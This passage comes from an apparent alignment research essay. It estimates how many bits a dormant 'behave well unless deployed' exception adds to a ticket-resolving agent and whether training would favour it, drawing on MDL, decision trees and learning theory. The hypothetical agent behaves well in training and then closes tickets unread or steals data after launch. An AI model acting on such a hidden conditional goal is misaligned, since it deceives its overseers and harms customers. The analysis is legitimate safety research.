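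B could also be missing. "A, unless deployed" with nothing after it takes only 30 bits in this code. Once deployed, the agent would stop trying to resolve tickets correctly and fall back on whatever the rest of the network does without that objective. That behavior may or may not be harmful, but it can be described without mentioning a second goal.

All these figures assume the network can swap objectives in and out. One commenter on *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* objected that we don't know how training could produce a general planning routine with the goals factored out. The author replied that without such a routine the case against branches is stronger. If an agent's skill consists of many habits that serve A, it has no corresponding habits for B and can't switch smoothly. Suppose pursuing B took fifty new habits of the form "when X, do Y", at 54 bits each.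 B would then take 2,700 bits. For the ticket agent this estimate is probably too high, since an agent that can resolve a ticket correctly already has the skills to close it unread. Quietly stealing customer data, however, would take additional skills.

### Decision trees pay for branches too

Machine learning researchers have measured the description length of branches since the 1980s, for reasons unconnected with deception. In *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Quinlan and Rivest (1989) asked how large a decision tree should be. A decision tree classifies an object by testing its attributes one at a time, and a tree with too many tests fits chance patterns in the data.

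They imagine two people with copies of the same table of objects and attributes. Only the sender's copy has the last column, which gives each object's class. The sender transmits a tree that predicts this column, followed by a list of exceptions, the objects the tree gets wrong. The best tree is the one that makes the whole message shortest. Since the receiver already has the attributes, they add nothing to the message's length, however difficult they were to measure. They play the same role as the features a network already represents.

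The questions do cost something. In Quinlan and Rivest's code, a leaf (an end point of the tree) is a 0 followed by a class. A question is a 1, then the name of an attribute, then the subtree for each answer. When there are two classes, replacing a leaf with a question adds

log₂(A − d′) + 2v − 1 bits,

where A is the number of attributes, d′ is the number already used on the way to that leaf, and v is the number of possible answers. Consider a yes-or-no question at the top of a tree, with 2²⁰ attributes to choose from. Naming the attribute takes 20 bits, and the rest of the formula gives 3, of which one marks the question and two describe the additional leaf. The split costs 23 bits even though both people know the answer for every object in the table.

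A question is worth adding to a decision tree if it shortens the list of exceptions by more bits than it adds to the tree. Quinlan and Rivest give an example in which the tree predicts which of 14 Saturday mornings suit an unspecified activity, using four attributes of each morning. Asking whether the humidity is high adds 5 bits to the tree and shortens the exceptions from about 14.0 bits to 11.9. The question is informative, but with so little data it adds more bits than it removes, and the best tree is a single leaf that gives the same answer for every morning.

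A dormant branch does worse than that. If "deployed" is "no" in every row of the table, a split on it sends all the objects to the same leaf. The split then adds 23 bits to the message without shortening the exceptions. Quinlan and Rivest first grow a large tree and then replace questions with leaves wherever this shortens the message, so their procedure would remove the split.

The same code gives a rough check on the 54-bit total for the ticket agent. With 2²⁴ attributes and 2²⁴ possible classes, a yes-or-no split at the top adds 24 bits for the attribute, 24 for the new class and 2 for markers, or 50 in total. The other 4 bits come from allowing more bits for "unless" and from the polarity bit, which a tree doesn't need because the order of its leaves shows which answer leads to which class.

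Later codes for trees also use bits to specify each split. *Finding Good Itemsets by Packing Data* (2019) uses one bit to mark a node as a leaf or a split and log K bits to name one of K attributes. As K grows, an attribute has to save more bits before it enters a tree. Similarly, a network with a richer world model is more likely to contain "deployed" but needs a slightly longer pointer to it. *Conditional Density Estimation with Histogram Trees* (2024) uses bits to name the variable and to specify the value at which to split it. The ticket agent would also need bits for a split value if "deployed" were a matter of degree. Quinlan and Rivest suggest choosing a cut-off from about √m of the m values in the data, so a feature with 65,536 distinct values would have 256 candidates. Picking one takes 8 bits, which would raise the total from 54 to 62.

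The contents of a decision tree's leaves can easily take longer to describe than the tests that lead to them. *Learning Bayesian Networks with Local Structure* (2013) uses Quinlan and Rivest's code for trees whose leaves contain probability distributions. It keeps the code despite a known inefficiency because the numbers in the leaves make up most of the description length. The ticket agent's exception is similar when B is more complicated than a single concept.

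Quinlan and Rivest did not regard their code lengths as the only correct ones, and they point out that choosing a code amounts to choosing a prior. Their trees were probably too small on two of their six data sets, where their error rates were 17.9% and 20.5%, compared with 13.6% and 14.9% for a rival method. When they counted each bit of exceptions twice, which makes questions easier to justify, the error rates fell to 11.5% and 13.5%. So encoding branches with too many bits can exclude real patterns. Counting exceptions twice would not help a dormant branch, though, because such a branch saves no bits of exceptions.

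### How few bits can change a trained network?

Trees are simple enough that we can count exactly how many bits a branch adds, but we can't do this for networks. There is some evidence that changing a few hundred bits can make a large difference to what a network does. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, froze a language model with about 7.6 billion parameters and trained a few additional numbers that adjust its weights. Training 13 numbers of 16 bits each, or 208 bits in all, raised the model's accuracy on a set of school-level maths problems from 76% to 91%. Training a single number raised it by about 4 percentage points.

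The method resembles conditional complexity. It takes as given the frozen network, the main directions in which each weight matrix acts, and a set of fixed random matrices. The 13 numbers set only how much to change the weights along combinations of these directions, and all the parts of the network they modify can share the same numbers. Someone with the frozen network and the random matrices would need only the 208 bits to reproduce the new behaviour.

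Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, took the approach further with ten models from four families. They tried different values for one to eight numbers without using gradients, and scored each attempt by the share of maths problems the model solved. With up to four numbers, this guided trial and error matched or exceeded the gains from reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that Morris and colleagues had used.

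These experiments make an estimate of 54 bits seem less far-fetched, but they measured something different. The models became better at maths on all problems, and nobody tried to install a new objective that applies only under some condition. The models probably had most of the ability already. Morris and colleagues note that models of this family may have seen similar problems before, and they found that larger models needed fewer trained numbers to get close to their best performance. That fits the idea that a short description is enough when the network already contains what it refers to.

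The number of bits also depended on the training method. When Morris and colleagues trained the model to imitate worked solutions instead of rewarding correct answers, 13 numbers brought it only to 83%, and matching the reward-based results took 100 to 1,000 times as many. They argue that imitation makes the model store irrelevant details of the examples, whereas a reward indicates what matters for the task. The reward gives no such signal about a dormant branch, because the ticket agent receives the same reward in training with or without the exception.

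## How many extra bits are enough to matter?

The itemised estimate for the ticket agent's exception came to 54 bits. Whether that is a lot depends on the comparison. Carlsmith compares the extra bits with the size of the network. At one parameter per bit, even 50 bits take up only one twenty-billionth of a trillion parameters. Under a simplicity prior, the same 50 bits make the conditional objective about 10¹⁵ times less likely than the unconditional one. Both calculations are correct, but they rely on different assumptions about training.

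### Capacity and odds

| Extra bits | Share of a trillion parameters | Odds under a simplicity prior |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1 in 500 billion | 4 to 1 |
| 10 | 1 in 100 billion | 1,024 to 1 |
| 54 | 1 in 18.5 billion | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ to 1 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 10³⁰¹⁰ to 1 |

The share of capacity an exception uses matters if training favours simplicity because parameters are scarce. Carlsmith finds this the most compelling reason to expect such a preference, since a simpler algorithm frees parameters for other uses that can increase reward. An exception then does only as much damage as losing the parameters it occupies. Suppose that doubling the size of the ticket agent's network would raise the share of tickets it resolves from 95% to 96%. At that rate, losing 54 parameters would leave about one more ticket in 1.3 trillion unresolved, an effect far too small to detect against the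 noise of training.

The odds matter if training arrives at an objective with probability proportional to 2^(−length). Carlsmith attributes this assumption to Hubinger in a footnote but does not take it for granted, so he can accept the estimate of 50 bits and still regard the difference as very small.

The odds come from counting possibilities. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, pads every program with arbitrary extra bits until all have the same length. Each bit a program saves leaves room for one more bit of padding, which doubles the number of padded versions. The same counting applies to an idealised network with 100 on–off settings. If pursuing A fixes 20 of them, the other 80 can take any value, so 2⁸⁰ different networks pursue A. An exception that fixes 5 more uses only 5% of the capacity, but it leaves 2⁷⁵ networks, which makes them 32 times rarer.

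In a network with a trillion settings, 54 extra bits are a negligible share, but they still make networks with the conditional goal 2⁵⁴ times rarer. This count gives the right odds if training works like drawing at random from all the networks that fit the data. Gradient descent may not closely resemble such a draw.

We could also make the odds true by definition, but then they would be uninformative. Carlsmith gives the example of a murder in a town of a thousand people, all equally likely to be guilty. "The murderer is a man" needs about one bit of evidence, while "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" needs more. Calling the first hypothesis simpler for that reason only restates that it is more probable. Similarly, if "54 bits longer" just meant "2⁵⁴ times less likely to come out of training", nobody could work out the number by counting pointers. The estimate for the ticket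 agent came from counting pointers, so turning it into odds is a claim about training that could be false.

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* assumes instead that when two programs perform equally well, training will usually pick the one its biases favour. On this view, the size of the difference hardly matters, and a single bit could be enough. The post can therefore concede that the exception adds very little length and still argue against it.

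Strong selection for short descriptions would also affect what the exception contains. Suppose "maximise hydrogen" were the shortest long-term goal available to a network with a detailed world model. Carlsmith points out that if the path of training made no difference, very strong selection for simplicity would then seem to favour schemers that aim to maximise hydrogen, even if they had been trained only to collect gold coins. By the same reasoning, the ticket agent's objective B would be whatever has the shortest pointer, which need not have anything to do with tickets. Carlsmith doubts the hydrogen prediction. If it is wrong because what training made salient matters more than length, the odds in the table are wrong too.

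### Why more data leaves the odds alone

Let C be the conditional objective "A, unless deployed, then B", and let D be everything that happened in training. Bayes' rule gives

P(C | D) / P(A | D) = [P(C) / P(A)] × [P(D | C) / P(D | A)].

The first ratio on the right is the prior odds, which are 2^(−54) for the ticket agent. The second ratio is 1, because both agents give the same replies with the same probabilities on every training ticket. So the odds after training are still 2^(−54), and more such tickets would not change them.

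This protects A, since nothing in the data can make up for the 54 bits. If training drew from this distribution and A and C were the only candidates, a company that trained a million agents a day would wait about 49 million years, on average, for one with the exception. But the data can't make the exception less likely either. If the branch needed only 4 bits, about one agent in 17 would have it, and training on more ordinary tickets would not lower that share.

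Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, turn this into a theorem about imitation. Developers often train a language model by reinforcement learning while penalising it for straying from a *base policy*, a model that predicts what a trusted person would do. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal base policy that keeps every computable hypothesis about that person and weights each by 2^(−length). They take an event E that has never happened, such as the next action being one that will probably send an email to the White House.

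For any hypothesis about the person, there is a second one that makes identical predictions until E occurs and afterwards predicts a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward. The second hypothesis is longer by at most

Δ = K(E) + K(U) + K(s) + d bits,

where U is the objective that defines reward, s is a number that the search for the policy needs, and d is a small constant for the search procedure and a few if-statements. The second hypothesis therefore starts with at least 2^(−Δ) of the weight of the first. While E has never occurred, both have made the same predictions, so the ratio is unchanged however long the person has been under observation. When E finally occurs, the base policy still gives some probability to behaviour that the person would never show, and a reinforcement learner can exploit it.

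More data helps in one respect, because a longer record includes more of the easily described events, so the simplest event that has not yet happened takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by comparing the simplest unprecedented event of your last month with that of your second month of life. But they prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Extra training therefore rules out short conditions as possible exceptions, but extremely slowly, and it never rules out a condition like "deployed" if every training episode takes place before deployment.

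Cohen and colleagues also tested how few bits an agent needs to switch its behaviour. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and a language model called Mixtral wrote the student's replies. A second model judged how positive those replies were, and the agent earned more reward for more positive ones. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum. There was a limit on how far the agent could depart in total from Mixtral's own predictions over a transcript of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). With a limit of 20 nats, or about 29 bits, the agent learned to say nothing. Most of the departure came in the first few replies, because once both sides had fallen silent, Mixtral predicted more silence. With a limit of 10 nats, or about 14 bits, the agent fell silent only some of the time.

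An allowance of 10 nats roughly corresponds to behaviour that the base policy produces once in 22,000 attempts. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps saying nothing to a student who is talking to them. Their explanation is that a predictor tends not to rule out behaviour that is simple to describe.

In this experiment, 29 bits did not prevent the switch, because the reward favoured silence. The ticket agent gets no extra reward in training for having the exception, so nothing offsets the exception's 54 bits. The experiment therefore shows that a few dozen bits give little protection against a switch that is rewarded, but not that training would install a dormant branch.

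### Nine thousand bits in a trillion

Christiano's earlier example (2021) of a network with two possible heads involves a much larger difference. The honest head takes 10,000 bits and the head that predicts human answers takes 1,000. The 9,000-bit difference is tiny beside the trillion-bit world model that both candidates share, but under a simplicity prior it favours predicting human answers by a factor of 2⁹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10²⁷⁰⁹. If the humans answered every training question correctly, the two heads fit the data equally well, so the difference in bits determines the outcome.

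Christiano responded by looking for a training method that would save as many bits as it takes to specify the honest head. The method first specifies half of the world model and both heads, which takes 500 billion bits plus 11,000. It then repeatedly fills in the other half at random until the two heads agree on every training question. One head reports what the humans in the world model would say, so the heads agree only if those humans use language correctly. If about one random completion in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ has this property, requiring agreement saves 10,000 bits in the second half. The total is then a trillion bits plus 1,000, the same as for the network that only predicts human answers.

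One commenter could not see how a network "spends" bits in this way. Halving a set of models for each bit makes sense if we draw models at random and reject the bad ones, but gradient descent adjusts a network's settings in small steps. The same objection applies to the odds for the ticket agent's exception.

Hubinger also thinks about training in bits. A reader of the 2022 post asked how Hubinger's confidence that training favours deception would change if a training method exerted two or four times as much pressure against it. Hubinger replied that these factors seemed too low, because they correspond to only one or two bits. Hubinger wrote that it would be surprising if deceptive and non-deceptive networks were that close together, in either direction, for almost any training setup. On this scale, making an exception four times less likely is a difference of two bits, less than the 5 we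 assigned to the word "unless".

In the same reply, Hubinger gave a roughly 90% probability that reinforcement learning in complex environments, scaled up indefinitely, would eventually lead to deception, and asked readers not to take such figures too seriously. Odds of nine to one correspond to only about 3 bits, but this doesn't contradict the claim that the separation is large. The 90% reflects uncertainty about which kind of network the training favours, and one can be unsure of the direction of a difference while being fairly sure that it is hundreds of bits.

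If differences of that size are common, the ticket agent's 54 bits may not matter much. They are enough to favor A over "A, unless deployed, then B", where everything else is equal. They aren't enough to favor A over a program that is hundreds of bits shorter, such as the planning program, which needs no branch.

### Adding up all the exceptions

So far we have priced one exception. But a developer who worries about hidden exceptions would be worried by many others too, and the prior gives some weight to each. "Unless the customers are real, then refund everyone" also has 54 bits in our code, and so does every other combination of a feature, a polarity and an objective. There are 2²⁴ × 2 × 2²⁴ = 2⁴⁹ of them, or about 560 trillion. Each has 2^(−54) of the weight of plain A, so together they have

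2⁴⁹ × 2^(−54) = 2^(−5) = 1/32.

So the chance of some exception is about 3%, even though the chance of the particular exception we started with is less than one in ten quadrillion.

The total can't be any higher, whatever code we use. This follows from the *Kraft inequality*, the earlier rule that the sum of 2^(−length) over the words of a prefix code never exceeds 1. Suppose an objective can have at most one exception, and "unless" takes 5 bits more than the mark that ends a plain objective. The possible continuations after "unless" must also form a prefix code, so their weights add up to at most 1. All the exceptions to A together therefore weigh at most 2^(−5) times as much as A. A different code could give "deployed" a much shorter name, but if the weights already add up to 1, other conditions must then get less weight.

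The result depends heavily on the length of "unless", which we made up. At 1 bit the ceiling would be a half, and at 10 bits it would be about a thousandth. The number of features no longer matters, because a richer world model makes each exception longer but also adds correspondingly more exceptions.

Hutter finds the same pattern in predictions about long runs. After n ravens, all black, a simplicity prior gives a probability of about 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor, that the next one isn't black, because the shortest way to describe such an exception is to say where it occurs. For most n this probability is at most about 1/n, but it is higher when n is easy to describe. A predictor that has seen the sun rise every day therefore assigns a higher probability to it failing to rise on day 2²⁰ than on a comparable day with no pattern in its number. But the sum of these probabilities over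 all n is bounded, so the predictor can't assign a high probability to an exception too often.

An exception that starts at a given ticket shows how training removes some of this weight. "From ticket 1,048,576 onwards, pursue B" has a short description, because the number is 2²⁰. It survives a training run of a million tickets, which ends before the exception applies. If the run continued for another 48,576 tickets, the agent would reach the exception, and the graders would notice if it started closing tickets unread.

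Most exceptions should give a developer no reason to worry. Many have conditions that hold during training, such as "if the account is overdue". If B does worse than A on those tickets, the data is evidence against the exception, and if B does better, the exception helps the agent do its job. Other conditions never hold, before or after launch. Some exceptions, such as "unless deployed, then A", change nothing. They are longer ways of writing A, so their weight should be counted with A's in the comparison. Many other objectives would be harmless after launch, such as greeting customers by their first names, or would fail so visibly that the company would switch the agent off within the hour.

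Some invented fractions show how quickly the total falls. Suppose one condition in 16 stays false throughout training and becomes true after launch, and one objective in 1,024 does serious harm that the company would be slow to notice. The weight of the dangerous exceptions is then

1/32 × 1/16 × 1/1,024 = 1/524,288

of the weight of A. This is still about 34 billion times the weight of the single exception we priced.

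Adding up the exceptions therefore supports the claim that an agent might have *some* exception much more than the claim that it has *this* one. Someone who expects "unless deployed, then close as many tickets as possible" in particular needs a reason beyond the total to think that training picks it out from the other 560 trillion.

### Wrong answers in training

The length of an exception is counted only once, while the penalty for failing to fit the data grows with each failure. Christiano argues that if the training answers contain mistakes a human would make, even a small advantage in fit for one of the two heads eventually outweighs the prior in a large enough dataset. At one bit per mistake, 9,000 mistakes would cancel the honest head's disadvantage if they counted in its favour, or double it if they counted against it.

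For the ticket agent, such failures are misfires, which any test that relies on clues will sometimes produce. Each one can make the agent close a ticket unread while the graders are watching. Suppose training involves a million decisions, the test misfires on one in 10,000, and each misfire makes the graded result 32 times less probable under C than under A. A factor of 32 is 5 bits, so the exception loses

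1,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 5 = 500 bits.

That is more than nine times the length of the whole branch. Added to the original 54 bits, it leaves the exception 554 bits behind plain A.

Misfires matter more than length once there are more than about 11, since 11 × 5 = 55. Over a million decisions, that means an error rate above roughly one in 93,000. Over a billion, the test would have to be wrong less than once in 93 million decisions to stay below the same limit. A feature that a network has learned for predicting its surroundings may be far less accurate than that, because an occasional error about deployment would do little harm to its other predictions.

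The figure of 5 bits per misfire is less certain than the multiplication. Closing a ticket unread is sometimes right, for example when the customer has already fixed the problem, and then the graders see nothing wrong. If half the misfires were like this, the loss would be 250 bits. Reinforcement learning also uses rewards instead of probabilities, so the 5 bits stand in for how strongly training penalizes an agent for failing a ticket.

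The theorem of Cohen and colleagues avoids this problem by definition. Their event E is unprecedented only if the test for it has never come out true, so a test that misfires in training doesn't qualify. The length K(E) must therefore include the bits needed to make the test precise enough to rule out false alarms.

That precision can be worth its length. In the earlier estimate, adding a clue to the test took 32 bits. This is worthwhile if the clue prevents at least seven misfires. Suppose that each new clue halves the error rate:

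| Clues added | Bits for the clues | Misfires expected | Bits lost to misfires | Total |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 500 | 500 |
| 1 | 32 | 50 | 250 | 282 |
| 2 | 64 | 25 | 125 | 189 |
| 3 | 96 | 12.5 | 63 | 159 |
| 4 | 128 | 6.3 | 31 | 159 |
| 5 | 160 | 3.1 | 16 | 176 |

The best choice is three or four clues, which brings the total to about 159 bits, or 213 with the original branch. With a billion training decisions instead of a million, the best test has 13 extra clues and the total rises to 477 bits. A thousand times as much training adds only about 320 bits because each clue removes a constant fraction of the errors. Real clues would probably overlap, so each would help less than the last and the total would rise faster.

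Another way to avoid misfires takes fewer bits. Training penalises the agent for believing it is deployed when it isn't, but not for the opposite mistake, which can only happen after launch. If the network represents deployment as a matter of degree, the exception could apply only when the evidence is overwhelming. Choosing a strict cut-off might take 8 bits and prevent nearly all the misfires. The agent would also fail to recognise many real deployments and keep resolving tickets correctly in them, so the exception would do less harm.

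Misfires also matter to someone who rejects the simplicity prior and thinks only about capacity. One misfire in 10,000 decisions could lose the agent up to one ticket in 10,000. By the earlier estimate, the 54 parameters that hold the branch are worth about one ticket in 1.3 trillion. Misfires could therefore reduce the agent's reward over a hundred million times as much as the space the branch takes up.

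## Does the answer change with the way description length is measured?

The 54 bits for the ticket agent's exception came from a made-up code with one entry for each feature and each objective, and a different code would change that number. Researchers also measure a neural network's description length in ways that don't use a list of features, and under several of these the exception adds nothing to the length.

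### How far a change of language can shift the comparison

A universal programming language can run programs written in any other language once it has an interpreter. If an interpreter for language V takes c bits to write in language U, then

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c for every x.

This is the *invariance theorem*. When we compare two objectives, a constant like c can enter twice, once for each direction of translation. Let C again be "A, unless deployed, then B", and suppose each interpreter takes 1,000 bits. If A is 54 bits shorter than C in one language, then under the theorem, C could still be up to 1,946 bits shorter than A in the other.

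Carlsmith notes that people often ignore the choice of language because it "only adds a constant", and doubts that this is safe when comparing the goals of AI systems. He suspects that many people in these discussions tacitly assume "simplicity realism", the view that simplicity is an objective property that every measure tracks imperfectly. He says that different measures do often agree, but that this could have many explanations.

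The theorem only permits a reversal, but an example by the philosopher Nelson Goodman shows how easily one can happen. An object is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. "Bleen" is the same with the colours swapped. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words imply different colours for emeralds that nobody examines before the date. "Grue" looks like the contrived word because its definition contains a condition. But someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and otherwise bleen".

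The same construction works for the ticket agent. Let "resolose" mean resolving tickets correctly in training and closing as many as possible once deployed, and let "closolve" mean the reverse. In a language with these as basic words, the conditional objective is one 24-bit entry. Plain resolving becomes "resolose, unless deployed, then closolve", which takes 24 + 54 = 78 bits, so the unconditional objective is now the longer one by 54 bits. Translating between the two languages takes two definitions of 78 bits each, so a constant of about 156 bits is enough to reverse the comparison.

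### Can the network's own features settle it?

Goodman answered that "green" is better entrenched because people have successfully used it in far more predictions. A trained network's features seem to play a similar role. If the network has a feature for "resolved correctly" and another for "deployed" but none for "resolose", the objective with the exception takes longer to describe in terms of those features, and we don't have to choose a description language ourselves.

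"Resolved correctly" and "resolose" agree on every training ticket, so a feature that tracks correct resolution throughout training could compute either one. Only its values on deployment inputs would distinguish them. Labelling the feature "resolved correctly" therefore assumes that the network generalises as intended. After training, experimenters can check this by running the network on realistic deployment inputs. The features are then a reasonable vocabulary for describing that network, but they come too late to explain why training produced it.

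Pretraining partly avoids this circle. A company would probably start from a language model that has already read about support desks, neglected customers and software launches. That text does distinguish resolving tickets from closing them after a launch, so the model has its vocabulary before the ticket training starts. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) state in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* that a solution's description length is relative to a learner, whose "primitives" can contain any amount of prior knowledge. They suggest that pretraining shortens the description of complex solutions because the network has already learned some of the structure. Features from pretraining are therefore the best available primitives for the ticket training, though ticket training can also change them.

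### What it takes to point at a direction

In many networks, a feature corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of a layer's values. If a layer holds 4,096 numbers, a later neuron reads a feature from it by multiplying each number by a weight and adding the results, so the 4,096 weights serve as the pointer.

If the sender and receiver already share a dictionary of 2²⁴ feature directions, naming one takes 24 bits. Without a dictionary, writing out the direction's 4,096 coordinates at 4 bits each takes 16,384 bits, nearly 700 times as many.

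An approximate direction takes fewer. Let r be the cosine of the angle between the direction we specify and the target, so that r = 1 is a perfect match and r = 0 is a right angle. Suppose both sides share an endless list of random directions. In d dimensions, the fraction of them that match the target with a cosine of at least r is roughly (1 − r²)^(d/2). The first good match therefore tends to come at about position 1/(1 − r²)^(d/2), and writing down that position takes about

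−(d/2) · log₂(1 − r²) bits.

| Cosine with the target | Bits, for d = 4,096 |
|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 30 |
| 0.2 | 121 |
| 0.5 | 850 |
| 0.9 | 4,907 |
| 0.998 | about 16,400 |

The formula leaves out a correction of a few bits. The last row matches the count of 4 bits per coordinate, which gives a cosine of about 0.998.

The stronger the signal, the less precise a match the agent needs. Suppose the layer's values for deployed and undeployed inputs lie 20 standard deviations apart along the target direction, with equal noise in all directions. At r = 0.5 the gap shrinks to 10 standard deviations, and a threshold halfway between misfires about three times in ten million. At r = 0.1 the gap is only 2, and the test misfires on about 16% of training inputs, which is far too often given the consequences of a misfire. But if the network represents deployment five times as strongly, r = 0.1 is as accurate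 as r = 0.5 was before, so 30 bits are enough for the accuracy that previously took 850.

The formula also shows how much the 24-bit dictionary contributes. With 24 bits to choose from a list of random directions, the best match has a cosine of only about 0.09 with the direction we want. The same 24 bits specify that direction exactly if the dictionary contains it, because the dictionary holds the remaining roughly 16,000 bits. This is the first thesis stated geometrically, and it fails if the network represents deployment along a direction that isn't in the dictionary.

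Researchers measure a related quantity in trained networks with *probes*, small classifiers that read a property from a network's internal values. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) counts the bits needed to transmit the property's labels to someone who has those values, including the bits for the probe itself. If a short probe can read a property, the network has already nearly computed it. Such a probe could replace our 24 bits with a measured number, although a network does not always use the properties that researchers can easily read from it.

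### Rewriting the program or counting the weights

Carlsmith distinguishes two notions of simplicity that people often conflate when discussing AI goals. *Re-writing simplicity*, which he attributes to Hubinger, is the length of the program we would get by rewriting the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. Our 54 bits are an estimate of this kind. Code that never runs still counts towards the program's length, so the dormant branch adds its full length. This assumes that the program must reproduce the whole algorithm. The shortest program that only had to reproduce the network's behaviour on training tickets would omit the branch.

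*Parameter simplicity* is roughly the number of parameters the network uses to encode the algorithm. Carlsmith often prefers it, partly because it avoids the arbitrary choice of a programming language, but he leaves open how to measure it.

The two notions give different figures for the same exception. If a single neuron detects "deployed" and switches the objective, it needs 4,096 incoming weights, a threshold and perhaps 4,096 outgoing weights, or 8,193 parameters in total. Conditional complexity counts the incoming weights as a 24-bit pointer, because they only copy a direction that the world model already contains. Carlsmith's estimate of at most 50 parameters assumed one parameter per bit, but an ordinary neuron needs more. His conclusion about capacity still holds, because 8,193 parameters are only about eight billionths of a trillion-parameter network.

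The number of parameters also depends on how we let the network vary. Engineers often adapt a large model by training a small add-on to its weight matrices. Morris and colleagues point out that the conventional version of this method needs at least as many parameters as the model's width, while their own version can use just one. The same change to a network could therefore count as thousands of parameters or as a handful.

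### Weights written only as precisely as necessary

We could also write down every weight and count the bits. At 32 bits per weight, all networks of the same architecture have the same description length. Adding the exception therefore doesn't make an agent's description longer, because we count the unused weights either way.

That code is also wasteful. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, use a set-up like Quinlan and Rivest's, in which the sender and receiver both have the images but only the sender has the labels. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training images in ten classes, listing the labels without a model takes 166,000 bits. Sending a trained network first, at 32 bits per weight, takes more than 428 million bits, so by this measure the network doesn't compress the labels at all.

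Hinton and van Camp proposed a better method in 1993, now known as the *variational code*. It specifies each weight only as precisely as the data require. The sender describes a range of weights that all do about equally well and picks one at random. That random choice can carry other information, which the receiver recovers, so the freedom left in the weights adds nothing to the length. The total is

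KL(β ‖ α) + the average number of bits for the labels.

Here α is the distribution of weights that both sides expect before training, β is the narrower distribution left afterwards, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures in bits how far β differs from α. If the data narrow a weight to a sixteenth of its original spread, that weight takes about 4 bits on average. If the data do not constrain a weight, β can equal α for that weight, which then takes no bits.

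The 4,096 weights that read "deployed" would take the same 16,384 bits as before if training tickets required the agent to read that direction precisely. But if the neuron stays off for every training ticket, small changes to these weights leave the replies unchanged. The best code for the labels then leaves the weights at their original spread and uses no bits on them, so it doesn't describe the branch at all. A receiver who draws weights from β would get an agent that resolves training tickets well but could behave in any way after launch.

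### Sending the labels without the network

Blier and Ollivier found a much shorter code that never sends the weights. Sender and receiver agree on an untrained network and a training procedure. The sender transmits the first labels with no help from the network, both sides train on them, and the network's predictions then shorten the code for the next batch. They repeat this until the receiver has all the labels. The total length of this *prequential code* is

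L = Σ −log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where pᵢ is the network trained on the labels before yᵢ. For CIFAR-10 it came to 45,300 bits, about half the best variational result of 89,000. Four ways of sending the same labels thus range from 45,000 bits to more than 428 million, and no two of these figures are close enough for a difference of 54 bits to show.

Once all the labels have been sent, the receiver can train on the complete data and obtain the sender's network. Every transmitted bit encodes a label, so Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, ask how many of those bits describe the network. They use the *regret*, the prequential length minus the length of the same labels under the finished network. They prove that when the network fits its training labels almost perfectly, the expected regret is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights, using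 a code based on the distribution of networks that the training algorithm produces.

If sender and receiver use the same random seed, the receiver can reproduce the whole network, including any dormant branch, without receiving any bits that describe the branch. A code based on what training produces gives shorter codewords to more common results, so if half of all training runs produced the exception, specifying it would take one bit. That length would be derived from how often training produces the exception, so it couldn't be used to predict that frequency.

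Yang and colleagues found that regret had a correlation above 0.9 with the gap between a network's error on its training data and its error on new data, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The new images came from the same source as the training images. A branch that stays dormant on both sets of images would not affect this result.

Marty and colleagues use prequential coding to predict when a network will adopt a more complicated solution. If the complicated solution takes ΔL more bits to describe and saves ΔD bits per example, it pays for itself after

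N = ΔL / ΔD

examples. They tested this with images of handwritten digits, which a network had to sort into small and large. Each image also had a misleading colour and a faint watermark from a bank of patterns. The watermark predicted the answer well, but using it meant memorising the patterns. With moderate amounts of data, networks relied on the digit's shape, and with more data they switched to the watermark. Larger banks delayed the switch. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

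In the same terms, a 54-bit branch that saves a thousandth of a bit per ticket would offset its own length after 54,000 tickets. A dormant branch saves no bits, so it never does, and the same is true in a decision tree.

Marty and colleagues measured the length of each solution by training networks on datasets in which only one feature carried information about the answer. Someone could measure the ticket agent's exception similarly, by training the agent on examples in which deployment varies and adding up its excess errors until it learned to switch. If that took 20 examples with 3 bits of excess error each, the exception would be 60 bits long. This measures how easily the agent learns the exception when the data call for it, but not how likely the agent is to acquire it when they don't.

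### How much room a solution takes up

For continuous weights, volume replaces the earlier count of networks with 100 on–off settings. A solution that tolerates small changes to its weights fills a larger region of the space of possible weights. A code can give larger regions shorter codewords, with −log₂ v bits for a solution that fills a fraction v of the space.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect this code to *singular learning theory*, the study of statistical models in which many parameter settings do the same thing. Classical results on description length assume that every setting gives a different model, which is false for neural networks. Near a solution, let V(ε) be the volume of settings whose loss (the error that training minimises) is at most ε above the solution's. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly like ε^λ, where λ is the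 *local learning coefficient*. They prove that, with n training examples, there is a code that describes the solution well enough in λ log n bits, plus smaller terms.

In a model with no redundancy, each parameter contributes ½ to λ. With a million examples, each parameter therefore takes ½ · log₂(1,000,000), or about 10 bits. If training tickets constrained all 8,193 parameters of the deployment neuron independently, the neuron would take about 82,000 bits. But if the neuron is off for every ticket, small changes to its weights don't change the training loss, so the weights add nothing to λ and the dormant branch has a length of zero.

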